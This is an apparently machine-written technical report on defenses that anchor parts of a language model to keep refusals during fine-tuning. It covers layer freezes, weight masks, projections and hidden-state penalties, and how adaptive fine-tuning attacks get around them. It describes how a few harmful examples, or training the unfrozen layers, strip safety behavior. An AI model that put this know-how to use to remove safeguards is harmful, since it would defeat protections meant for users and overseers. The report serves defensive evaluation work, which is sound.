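# Adaptive fine-tuning attacks on localized safety anchors, and how to test whether the anchors last

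## What a localized safety anchor is and who might try to break it

A localized safety anchor is a constraint that holds one part of a language model near its safe state while someone trains the model further, or pulls it back afterwards. The part may be a set of weights, a block of layers, a direction in the model's internal activations, the activations themselves, or the first few positions of the output. Researchers choose the part because some measurement suggests that the model's refusal of harmful requests depends on it. If refusal does depend on a small region, a developer could protect that region and keep the refusals while the rest of the model learns freely. Whether this works depends a good deal on who runs the training and what that person knows about the anchor.

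### Fine-tuning and the loss of refusal

A language model consists of billions of numbers, its weights or parameters, arranged in a stack of layers. Text enters as tokens (words or fragments of words), each layer transforms a list of numbers for every token, and the last layer yields a probability for each possible next token. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small dataset, in which each example pairs a prompt with the response the trainer wants. The training program measures how improbable the model currently makes that response (the loss), works out for each weight which direction of change would lower the loss (the gradient), and moves the weights a small distance that way. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as finding the change in weights $\Delta\theta$ that minimizes

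$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $s_i$ and $u_i$ for the system prompt and the user's message, and $a_i$ for the wanted answer. Nothing in this expression refers to safety. Any weight may move, and any earlier training may come undone, if that makes the wanted answers more probable. The trainer also chooses a learning rate (how far the weights move at each step), an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into movements) and a number of epochs, or passes through the data.

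Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of compute and memory for a large model. Many people therefore use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small addition $BA$, so the model computes with $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ is $d \times k$, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. Freezing $W_0$ doesn't protect the model's safety behavior, because that behavior depends on the sum. To keep a layer unchanged under LoRA, the trainer has to leave it without an adapter.

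Developers also use fine-tuning to teach refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) lists the usual methods: instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and direct preference optimization, a simpler way to train on people's preferences between responses. The training data can be very simple. One example in *Antibody* (2026) pairs a question about making a bomb with a one-line apology and refusal. An attacker instead trains the model on harmful prompts paired with compliant answers.

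Fine-tuning on very few harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, then gave them 330 other harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received the worst grade.

| Harmful examples in training | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
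|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run cost less than 20 cents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five weight updates on Llama-2. Newer models are no more resistant. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained six models from four families on 100 harmful examples each, and refusal fell from above 0.9 to 0.06 or less in all six. Harmless data can accidentally do some of the same damage. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, one epoch on Alpaca, a common set of ordinary instructions, raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2.

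Studies report either a refusal rate, the share of harmful test prompts that the model explicitly declines, or an attack success rate, the share that it answers harmfully. The two rates don't always add up to 100%, because a model can avoid giving a harmful answer without explicitly declining. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers both ways, with a list of refusal phrases and with Llama Guard, a classifier that labels answers safe or unsafe. The two scores disagreed on 9,653 answers, and 92% of those contained no recognizable refusal phrase but were labeled safe. Often the model restated the request and said that the act was illegal. A defense can therefore reduce harmful answers even if it fails to preserve explicit refusals.

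### A frozen block of layers

Localization means any method that names part of a model as carrying a behavior, and the located region is the part it names. The plainest anchor built on a localization is a freeze. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, identified a contiguous block of layers in the middle of the model as crucial for telling malicious questions from normal ones. Their defense, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning or SPPFT, blocks updates to those "safety layers" during fine-tuning while the other layers learn as usual. They found that it preserved safety far better than full fine-tuning did, at little cost to performance. (One step in drawing the block's edges is in doubt: *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it.)

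Lee and colleagues tested a version of this freeze on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They froze the lower 18, including the middle layers where their measurements had located the recovery of refusal, and trained the other 14 on harmful examples. After training on five examples, the model still refused 91% to 96% of harmful test prompts, about as many as before the attack, while the same model without the freeze refused at most 5%. After 100 examples, the frozen model refused at most 1%. The weights in the 18 frozen layers had not changed. Instead, training the other layers had created an alternative pathway, a route to harmful answers that does not require changing the located region.

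*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) uses "anchoring" more broadly, for any defense meant to make training on harmful data ineffective, whether or not it singles out a place in the model. The paper contrasts this with "self-destruction", in which harmful training goes ahead but wrecks the model's general ability. In this report, a localized anchor needs both a named region and a constraint.

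### Who controls the training

In provider-run fine-tuning, a customer uploads data and the company that owns the model does the training. The customer then uses the result through the company's servers and never has access to the weights. According to *Surgery* (2026), this arrangement makes the provider wholly responsible for safety. The provider also controls the training program, so a freeze stays in force throughout training. When Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, they could choose only one training setting, the number of epochs.

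The customer does control the data, and filtering it is a weak remedy. In that study, OpenAI's 2023 moderation of training data flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples. Another ten examples contained no toxic text and only trained the model to take on an obedient persona. They passed every filter tested and brought the harmfulness rate to 87.3%. *Surgery* therefore assumes that a proportion $p$ of the customer's data is harmful and that the provider cannot separate it from the rest. An anchor in this setting has to withstand bad data, including data that someone chose with the anchor in mind.

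In the open-weight setting, the attacker has downloaded the weights and runs the training. *SDD* (2025) concludes that constraints on the training process are ineffective, because the attacker may use any data and any loss function, and that the defense has to be in the model before release. A freeze doesn't meet this requirement because it is an instruction to the training program and doesn't change the weights. If a developer releases a model and recommends SPPFT, the downloaded weights are identical to those of the undefended model. The developer can only defend the model through the released weights, for instance by training it beforehand so that harmful updates have little effect. Even then, as Zloczower and colleagues point out, the defender commits to one defense, and the attacker inspects the result before deciding how long to train.

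Attackers with open weights may also have the resources to train on far more than a few dozen examples. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to remove refusals and raise its skill in dangerous fields. The attacker in that study cannot train a comparable model from scratch but can do substantial additional training, including reinforcement learning with the software OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

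*SLDR* (2026) sorts defenses by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. Its own defense acts after fine-tuning, restoring selected layers through an adapter that switches on only for queries that look malicious. This suits a provider who hosts the finished model, but someone running the model on their own machine could leave the adapter out.

### Durability as a curve

Attackers' resources vary widely, so we learn little about an anchor from its score after one attack. The useful measure is durability, which is how well safety survives as the attack budget grows. It should be measured alongside the model's capability. The budget includes harmful examples, training steps, tokens, computing time and the number of settings the attacker can try.

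*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) gives the idea a formal shape. Let $f(M_t)$ be the harmfulness of the model after $t$ steps of the attacker's training, and $\phi$ the most harm the defender will accept. A defense has strong resistance if

$$f(M_t) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t,$$

however long the attacker trains. It has weak resistance if harmfulness does cross $\phi$ but only after many steps, and the defender then tries to push that crossing beyond what attackers can pay for. A separate condition, stability, requires the defended model to perform about as well on harmless tasks as the original.

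Capability should be measured during the attack as well as before it. An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and competent, and has no use for one that can no longer write coherently. A low harmfulness score could mean that the model stayed safe or that it stopped working. Zloczower and colleagues therefore record harmfulness and capability at 21 points along each attack, for both the defended model and an undefended reference, which is the same model without the defense under the same training recipe.

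Testing a defense against only one number of harmful examples can be misleading. The freeze on Llama-3.1-8B held at five and ten examples, but it had collapsed by 25 and left almost no protection at 100. An evaluator who stopped at ten would have reported a success. More training also doesn't always make a model more harmful. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on the ten persona examples, the harmfulness rate was 72.1% after five epochs and 68.2% after ten. An attacker can keep the most harmful checkpoint, so evaluators need results from throughout training as well as from the end.

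### Attacks that take the defense into account

How informative a curve is depends on the attack used to produce it. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker chooses with knowledge of the defense, rather than one fixed in advance. The argument for requiring such attacks comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that someone has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier gets them wrong. Attackers find these inputs by following gradients, much as fine-tuning does, but they change the pixels instead of the weights.

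In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of them relied on making the gradient missing, random or otherwise useless. Adversarial examples still existed for these models, but the standard attack could no longer find them. By approximating the damaged gradients, the researchers broke six of the seven defenses completely and the other in part. They also noted that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. Fine-tuning defenses run a similar risk, since slow progress early in harmful training may only mean that the defense hinders one optimizer at one learning rate.

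*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives advice on avoiding such failures. Evaluators should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. They should not run existing attacks at default settings, because people tuned those settings against older defenses. They should also double the number of attack iterations and check whether the success rate rises. If it does, the first attack stopped too early, and its result is not good evidence about the defense. The paper notes that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

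Their rules also apply to attackers. An attack breaks a defense only if it stays within the conditions the defense claims to cover. Deleting SPPFT's freeze from the training program shows that the method cannot protect open weights, but to refute SPPFT as a tool for providers, an attack must defeat it with the freeze in place.

By 2020 nearly every new defense came with some kind of adaptive evaluation, but these evaluations could miss attacks that worked. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defenses they took from the main conferences. A common fault in the original evaluations was to reuse an "adaptive" attack designed for a different defense. The attacks that worked were mostly simpler than those in the original papers, but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues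 concluded that designing adaptive attacks can't be automated.

The doubling check also applies to fine-tuning, with one complication. An image attacker may change each pixel only within a small limit, so the attack eventually stops improving with more steps. Fine-tuning has no such limit on weight changes, and someone who trains long enough is in effect building a new model. If harmfulness rises after twice the steps, that refutes a claim of lasting protection, but not a claim that the defense makes the attack take more resources, provided its designers said how much more.

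According to Lee and colleagues, SPPFT was originally tested against backdoor data (examples that plant a hidden trigger) and ordinary instructions, but not against an attacker who knew which layers were frozen. It is therefore unclear whether this anchor, or others like it, would last once the attacker adapts. It is also unclear what a failure would show about where safety is located, since the localization may have picked the wrong layers or the attacker may have bypassed the right ones.

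## How anchors locate a region and hold it in place

To build a localized anchor, a designer first uses measurements to find the part of the model that refusal seems to depend on, then picks a rule that limits how training can change that part. The steps are largely independent. For example, a designer can freeze any set of weights, regardless of how they were chosen.

### Scoring single weights

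The most direct way to learn whether a weight matters for refusal is to set it to zero and see whether the model still refuses. Nobody can do this one weight at a time for a model with seven billion of them, so Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, estimated the effect from gradients. They used SNIP, a score from research on pruning, which means deleting weights that a network can do without. For one weight $W_{ij}$ and one example $x$ (a prompt with its response), the score is

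$$I(W_{ij}, x) = \left| W_{ij} \cdot \nabla_{W_{ij}} \mathcal{L}(x) \right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on that response. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as the weight moves, and setting the weight to zero moves it by exactly its own size. The product therefore approximates the change in loss that deletion would cause, assuming that the rate stays constant along the way.

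Wei and colleagues averaged this score over harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, together with the refusals that Llama-2-7b-Chat gave. A high average doesn't make a weight specific to safety, though. To refuse a question about fraud, a model has to understand the question and write a grammatical sentence, and the weights that do this work score highly too. So the researchers scored every weight a second time on ordinary instructions and subtracted:

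$$S(p,q) = S_{\text{safety}}(q) - S_{\text{utility}}(p)$$

Here $S_{\text{safety}}(q)$ contains the $q$% of weights in each row of a matrix with the highest safety scores, and $S_{\text{utility}}(p)$ contains the $p$% with the highest scores on ordinary instructions. The set difference keeps the weights that matter for refusing but matter little for following ordinary instructions.

That set was small. Deleting about 3% of the weights in the Llama-2 chat models raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, with little loss of accuracy on six ordinary tasks. Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so the figure may overstate how many answers were harmful.

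They also looked for safety in larger units. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple components, or ranks, each of which writes to a single output direction. The researchers identified the directions the model uses most when it refuses and when it follows ordinary instructions, then deleted the refusal components that lie at right angles to the ordinary ones. Deleting about 2.5% of the ranks was enough to break refusal, and a LoRA adapter of sufficient rank can make the same deletion.

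Deletion experiments show which weights the existing refusals need, but not whether training could produce harmful answers by changing other weights. When Wei and colleagues froze their region and fine-tuned the rest, the freeze resisted only minor changes to the model.

Deletion is also a poor imitation of fine-tuning, which nudges weights and rarely sends them to zero. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, replaced the weight's size in the score with an estimate of how far fine-tuning would move it. Their measure, Expected Safety Impact or ESI, is

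$$\mathrm{ESI}(\theta_i) = \left| \sigma(\theta_i) \cdot \nabla_{\theta_i} S(\theta) \right|$$

The standard deviation $\sigma(\theta_i)$ estimates movement. $S(\theta)$ is the average probability, according to a judge model, that the model's own answer to a harmful prompt is safe. A safe answer counts even if it contains no stock apology. Gradients can't pass through the choice of a discrete token, so the researchers gave the judge a smooth blend of candidate tokens instead of finished text.

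To check the ranking, they added random noise to the top 1% of weights and measured the attack success rate on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests.

| Model | No noise | Noise on random 1% | Noise on top 1% by SNIP | Noise on top 1% by ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.3% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.2% | 3.5% | 9.8% | 24.2% |

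Adding noise to randomly chosen weights had almost no effect, so both scores do identify sensitive weights. The comparison between the scores is somewhat unfair to SNIP, because SNIP predicts the effect of deleting a weight and this test only added noise.

The location of the top-scoring weights depended on the type of model. In the two Llama models, which are dense (every token passes through all the weights), many were in the middle layers, especially in the attention value matrices, which determine what information one token passes to another. In mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which send each token through a few of many parallel subnetworks, the top-scoring weights were mostly in the late layers. If ESI is right, a middle-layer freeze designed on dense models would protect the wrong part of a mixture-of-experts model.

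### Searching for a block of layers

The search behind SPPFT, the layer freeze described earlier, looks for whole layers rather than scoring individual weights. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* describes two stages. In the first, the researchers give the model normal and malicious questions and compare the internal vectors at each layer. The layers where the vectors for the two kinds of question begin to differ give a rough range.

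They then narrow the range using over-rejection, the refusal of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. They multiply the weights in a candidate block of layers by a constant and observe how the model's answers to these questions change. If the block controls refusal, scaling it should make the model refuse noticeably more or fewer of them. The researchers use this change to set the block's first and last layers.

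The vector comparison shows where the model represents a difference between questions, which may not be where it produces a refusal. The scaling test comes closer to measuring cause and effect, so it matters that *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* failed to reproduce the result. The search identified no block in any of the four models tried.

### Whether different data lead to the same region

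All these methods start from a set of harmful questions that someone happened to choose. If a model has a real safety region, another reasonable set of questions should lead to roughly the same one. The same 2026 study tested this by running each method on ten datasets and computing the overlap of the resulting regions $S_0, \dots, S_9$:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_9|}$$

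A value of 1 means all ten regions are identical. In most settings the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72, and it dropped sharply once the researchers removed the weights that also mattered for ordinary instructions. With SNIP on Llama-2-7b-Chat, using the top 1% of weights for safety and the top 2% for utility, the overlap fell from 0.29 to 0.18. With a method that scores whole rows and columns of the weight matrices, it fell further on the same model, from 0.62 to 0.16.

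These numbers are low but above chance, since ten random draws of 1% of the weights would have practically nothing in common. The measure is also strict, because one unusual dataset out of ten can remove a weight from the intersection. The methods seem to find a core of weights shared across datasets, plus many others that depend on the dataset used. This is a problem for someone building an anchor, because freezing the weights found with one dataset leaves free many that another dataset would have identified. Subtracting the utility weights makes the problem worse, but a designer needs that step so that the model can still learn new tasks.

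### Freezing the region

Once the designer has a region, the strictest rule is to forbid any change to it. The training program multiplies the gradient by a mask $m$, which is 0 for protected weights and 1 for the others:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(m \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L})$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. SPPFT masks whole layers. Qi, Wu and colleagues mask individual weights with the highest ESI scores, in a method they call Safety Preserving Adaptation or SPA. In both cases the remaining weights can move any distance in any direction, and whoever runs the training has to apply the mask at every step.

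The original tests of both methods were mild. Lee and colleagues point out that SPPFT was tested only against backdoor data and ordinary instructions. SPA's main result is that safety fell by no more than 1% after 1,000 iterations of instruction tuning on different tasks. That is good evidence about customers whose ordinary data weakens refusals by accident, but we can infer little from it about customers who are trying to remove them.

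In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) question whether individual weights are the right things to freeze. They selected 10%, 30% or 50% of all the weights in a safety-trained Llama-2-7B for their relevance to safety, froze them, and fine-tuned the rest on an ordinary task. They then averaged the model's vulnerability scores across four kinds of harmful prompting, where lower scores are safer.

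| What was frozen | Vulnerability score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.84 |
| 10% of weights | 33.95 |
| 30% of weights | 21.44 |
| 50% of weights | 18.43 |
| 10% of coefficients after a change of coordinates | 14.67 |

Freezing half of the model's weights helped only slightly more than freezing 30%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to safety being spread over many weights at once, so that no selection of individual weights captures it. Their method, WSR-Tune, first rewrites each weight matrix in new coordinates. It collects the inputs $H$ that the matrix receives while the model processes harmful prompts and refusals, computes $HH^\top = U\Sigma U^\top$, and sets $\widetilde{W} = WU$. This doesn't change the model's behavior, but each new coefficient corresponds to a principal direction of those inputs. WSR-Tune then freezes the coefficients with the largest gradients on safety data and trains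 the rest.

The result means that where safety is located depends partly on how one describes the weights, because a behavior can be diffuse in one set of coordinates and fairly compact in another. The comparison used fine-tuning data from an ordinary task, so it doesn't show how well the compact version would withstand deliberate harmful training.

### Penalizing movement off a direction

A softer rule lets the model move anywhere but adds a cost for moving in some directions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, take their direction from the alignment process itself:

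$$d = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unaligned}}$$

This is the difference between a chat model's weights and those of the base model it came from. The researchers observed that a model could move a long way along $d$ and stay safe, while short moves in the direction of harmful fine-tuning quickly made it unsafe. They call the shape of this safe area a "narrow safety basin". Their method, Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning, splits each update $\Delta W$ into a part along $d$ and a part orthogonal to it, and penalizes the orthogonal part:

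$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \left\| C^{\perp} \Delta W \right\|^2, \qquad C^{\perp} = I - d\,(d^\top d)^{-1} d^\top$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Movement along $d$ is not penalized, and training can still move the weights in other directions if this lowers the task loss by more than the penalty adds. The provider has to run the training with this extra term and needs the weights of an unaligned version of the model to compute $d$.

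The reason for penalizing every change off $d$ is weaker than the basin picture suggests. After fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on between 10 and 500 harmful examples, Yang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.0006 between the weight change and $d$, where 0 means exactly orthogonal. They take this as evidence that harm lies off the alignment direction. But random directions also scored only 0.0085, because almost any two directions are nearly orthogonal in a space with so many dimensions. If $d$ is a single direction, the penalty covers nearly every possible update and acts much like a limit on the total size of the update. It may well protect the model, but little of that protection would come from having located a particular direction.

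In the main tests, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat with LoRA for ten epochs on 1,000 examples, mostly from the news-classification task AG News. The harmful score is the share of unsafe answers to malicious instructions that the model hasn't seen in training.

| Harmful fraction | Without the penalty | With AsFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 16.4% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 17.6% | 4.0% |
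| 15% | 24.4% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 46.8% | 6.0% |

Accuracy on the task stayed about the same. The source of the harmful examples mattered. When 10% of the data came from BeaverTails, a large set of unsafe questions and answers, the score rose to 14.4% with AsFT, compared with 37.2% without it. Yang and colleagues also varied the learning rate and tried full fine-tuning, which is more than many defense papers do, but in their default setup the attacker doesn't choose the training recipe.

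### Projecting updates

Another approach allows only updates that leave the model's internal computations on harmful prompts unchanged. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply it to the output matrix of a layer's feed-forward network, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. They run the safe model on harmful prompts that it refuses and collect the inputs to this matrix as the columns of $X$. An update $\Delta W$ has no effect on the matrix's outputs for these prompts if $\Delta W X = 0$.

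To find such updates, the researchers compute $XX^\top$ and keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues fall below a small threshold. These are input directions that the harmful prompts hardly use. With those eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat{U}$, the projection is

$$\Pi = \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top, \qquad \Delta W \leftarrow \Delta W\,\Pi, \qquad (W + \Delta W\,\Pi)X \approx WX$$

The matrix can still learn to respond differently to any input in the unused directions. The provider computes $\Pi$ once and applies it at each training step. The published algorithm projects the gradient and then takes a plain gradient step. An optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, could move the update partly out of the permitted directions unless the program projects it again.

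The guarantee covers one matrix and assumes that its inputs stay the same. Peng and colleagues show what happens otherwise. If a layer computes $y = f(Wh)$ from an input $h$, a small change in its output is approximately

$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0 h_0) \odot (W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0)$$

Projection removes the term $\Delta W\,h_0$ for the chosen prompts. The term $W_0\,\Delta h$ remains because other parts of the model may change and send the layer different inputs. Holding the activations fixed instead works on the reference prompts, but on a new prompt with input $h'$, the term $\Delta W\,h'$ can take any value.

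Peng and colleagues conclude that constraining weights alone or activations alone is insufficient. The derivation shows that each constraint leaves one term uncontrolled, but experiments must test whether training will produce harmful answers through that term. The weight constraint leaves a gap only if some weights are free to change, because if every weight were fixed, the same prompt would always produce the same activations. The argument therefore applies most strongly to localized anchors, which leave other weights free by design.

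Peng and colleagues' defense, Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC), constrains both weights and activations. To constrain activations, they train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. About 70% of its training text consists of harmful prompts that the model refuses. During fine-tuning, the provider runs some harmful prompts alongside each batch of customer data and penalizes changes in the features tied to refusal. They tested CWAC on four models and five ordinary tasks, with varying fractions of harmful data, and it had the lowest harmful scores of the defenses they compared.

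### Matching a cached hidden state

*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha et al., 2026) constrains only the end of the model. Just before choosing a token, a language model condenses everything it has read into one vector, the final hidden state $h$. It then scores each candidate token $t$ as $h^\top w_t$, where $w_t$ is a fixed vector for that token. A model can compute $h$ in many ways, but it has to use this scoring step for every token it writes.

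In their method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization or SBR, the provider picks a few dangerous questions, runs the safe model on them once and stores the final hidden states $h_{\text{ref}}$. Fine-tuning then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \left\| h - h_{\text{ref}} \right\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss on the customer's data and the second term is an average over the stored questions. All the trainable weights remain free to move as long as $h$ comes out nearly the same on those questions. The method needs no search for a region, since the architecture already determines where the final hidden state is. It does need a provider who keeps the penalty in the training program and the token vectors fixed.

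The stored state belongs to the last token of the question, so the penalty directly controls only how the model begins its answers to the stored questions. Other questions, and the rest of each answer, are protected only if the effect carries over to them. It apparently carried over in the main tests, which used eight stored questions and 10% harmful data, since the average harmful score was 5.68%, compared with 70.70% without a defense.

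The AsFT team and Lu and colleagues both fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples for AG News, 10% of them harmful. The undefended model reached a harmful score of 17.6% in the AsFT study and 69.7% in the study by Lu and colleagues. The models, harmful examples and training settings all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. But AsFT's score of 4.0% came against an attack that did far less damage to the undefended model, so it can't be compared directly with SBR's score.

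### Anchors on output tokens and early positions

An anchor can also constrain the model's output probabilities. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025) finds that safety training changes these probabilities mainly over the first few output tokens. If most of the difference between a safe and an unsafe model is there, a trainer can keep the probabilities at those positions close to the safe model's and let later ones adapt to the task.

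Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, select particular words instead of positions. They have a safety-trained model answer harmful questions and compare the probability it gives each possible token with the probability its base model gives. The tokens with the largest average increase over the base model become the "safety tokens". The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

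The researchers then changed the scores of the top 50 tokens directly in Qwen2.5-7B. Increasing the scores cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while banning the tokens raised it only to 41.5%. Wang and colleagues infer that safety depends strongly on these tokens. However, pushing a model towards "I cannot" will make it refuse almost anything, and the small effect of the ban suggests that the model can often avoid a harmful answer using other words.

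The PACT defense adds a penalty when the fine-tuned model's probabilities for safety tokens drift from those of the original model, and the penalty is stronger for the tokens that showed the largest increase. Other tokens and the model's weights are mostly unconstrained. The provider has to run the original model alongside the one in training. It runs the original both with and without the customer's prompt, because a harmful prompt and the start of a compliant answer can lower the original model's tendency to refuse. When up to 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, attack success rates after fine-tuning were between 5.75% and 9.27% on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and between 13.5% and 29.5% on HarmBench.

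## Changing which parameters are trained

An attacker who knows that certain layers are frozen can simply train the others. This defeats the freeze only if training those layers alone can make the model give harmful answers. A model with two weights can show how a freeze can affect an attack and how easily someone can misread the result.

### A freeze in a two-weight model

Suppose a model's output is the sum of two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, which both start at zero. The attacker wants the output to be 1, and trains with a learning rate of 0.05 on the loss

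$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2$$

Let $e = 1 - w_1 - w_2$ be the remaining error. The gradient for each weight is $-e$, so each training step adds $0.05e$ to every weight the attacker can change. With both weights free, the output moves by $0.1e$ per step, so the error shrinks as $0.9^t$ and reaches 10% of its starting value in 22 steps. With $w_1$ frozen, the output moves by only $0.05e$ per step and the error shrinks as $0.95^t$. It is still at 32% after 22 steps and takes 45 steps to reach 10%.

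Freezing $w_1$ only delays the attack. Given enough steps, $w_2$ climbs to 1 instead of 0.5 and makes up for the frozen weight. An evaluator who stopped both runs at step 22 would see three times as much error left in the frozen model and might wrongly conclude that the freeze works. The delay also doesn't show that $w_1$ was special, because freezing $w_2$ instead gives exactly the same curve.

In a different model, the freeze would block the attack. Suppose the output were the product $w_1 w_2$, with $w_1$ starting at 0 and $w_2$ at 1. Freezing $w_1$ would keep the output at zero whatever the attacker did to $w_2$, while freezing $w_2$ would still let the attacker raise $w_1$. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs a matched freeze, a control that freezes the same number of layers or parameters elsewhere in the model. The evaluator also has to train long enough for the attack to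 succeed if the freeze only delays it.

### Freezing individual weights

Wei and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on Llama-2-7b-Chat. They ranked the weights by their importance for refusal, froze increasing shares of the top-ranked weights, and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table gives the attack success rate, which again counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success.

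| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.61% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.22% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Deleting about 3% of the weights broke this model's refusals, but freezing more than three times that share made almost no difference to fine-tuning. With 100 examples, even freezing two thirds of the weights lowered the success rate by only five points. Freezing clearly helped only with ten examples, where training is short and a delay matters most. The training data was harmless, so nobody in this experiment was even trying to remove the refusals.

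To explain the result, Wei and colleagues cite *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a study of toxic text in the older model GPT-2. In that study, preference training taught the model to bypass the regions responsible for toxic text but didn't remove its ability to produce it. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may likewise create alternative pathways around refusal. Their table is consistent with that idea but can't confirm it, because it has no control that freezes the same number of other weights. The drop from 53% to 23% at ten examples could therefore come from protecting the right weights or just from leaving the attacker only a third of the model to train.

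### Freezing the located layers

Lee and colleagues included the missing control, a matched freeze at the opposite end of the model. They attacked six models with 100 harmful examples each and compared this control with freezing the located layers and with freezing nothing, repeating every run with three random seeds. The located layers ran from the first layer up to the transition depth, the shallowest layer at which inserting the clean model's activations restores at least half of the recoverable refusal. The attacker trained LoRA adapters on the unfrozen layers.

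The table gives the range of refusal rates over the three seeds, with layers numbered from zero.

| Model | Located layers | Before attack | No freeze | Located freeze | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96% | 0% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100% | 1–6% | 0–3% | 1–4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–2% | 6–7% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–1% | 0–2% |
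| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99% | 0–1% | 0% | 2–7% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93% | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% |

At this dose, the located freeze preserved almost no refusals on any model. On Yi-1.5-9B, the attacker could train only eight of 48 layers, but that was enough to remove nearly all refusals. Because refusal was close to zero in every condition, comparison with the matched freeze can't show whether the located layers were special. The comparison is informative at lower doses, where the located freeze did better on several models, and on a second measure of harm.

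The attack was adaptive only in a limited sense. The attacker knew which layers were frozen and trained the others, but otherwise kept the same recipe. The failure is stronger evidence against the defense because the attack worked without a better dataset or a learning rate tuned to the restricted model.

### Full fine-tuning and the published bands

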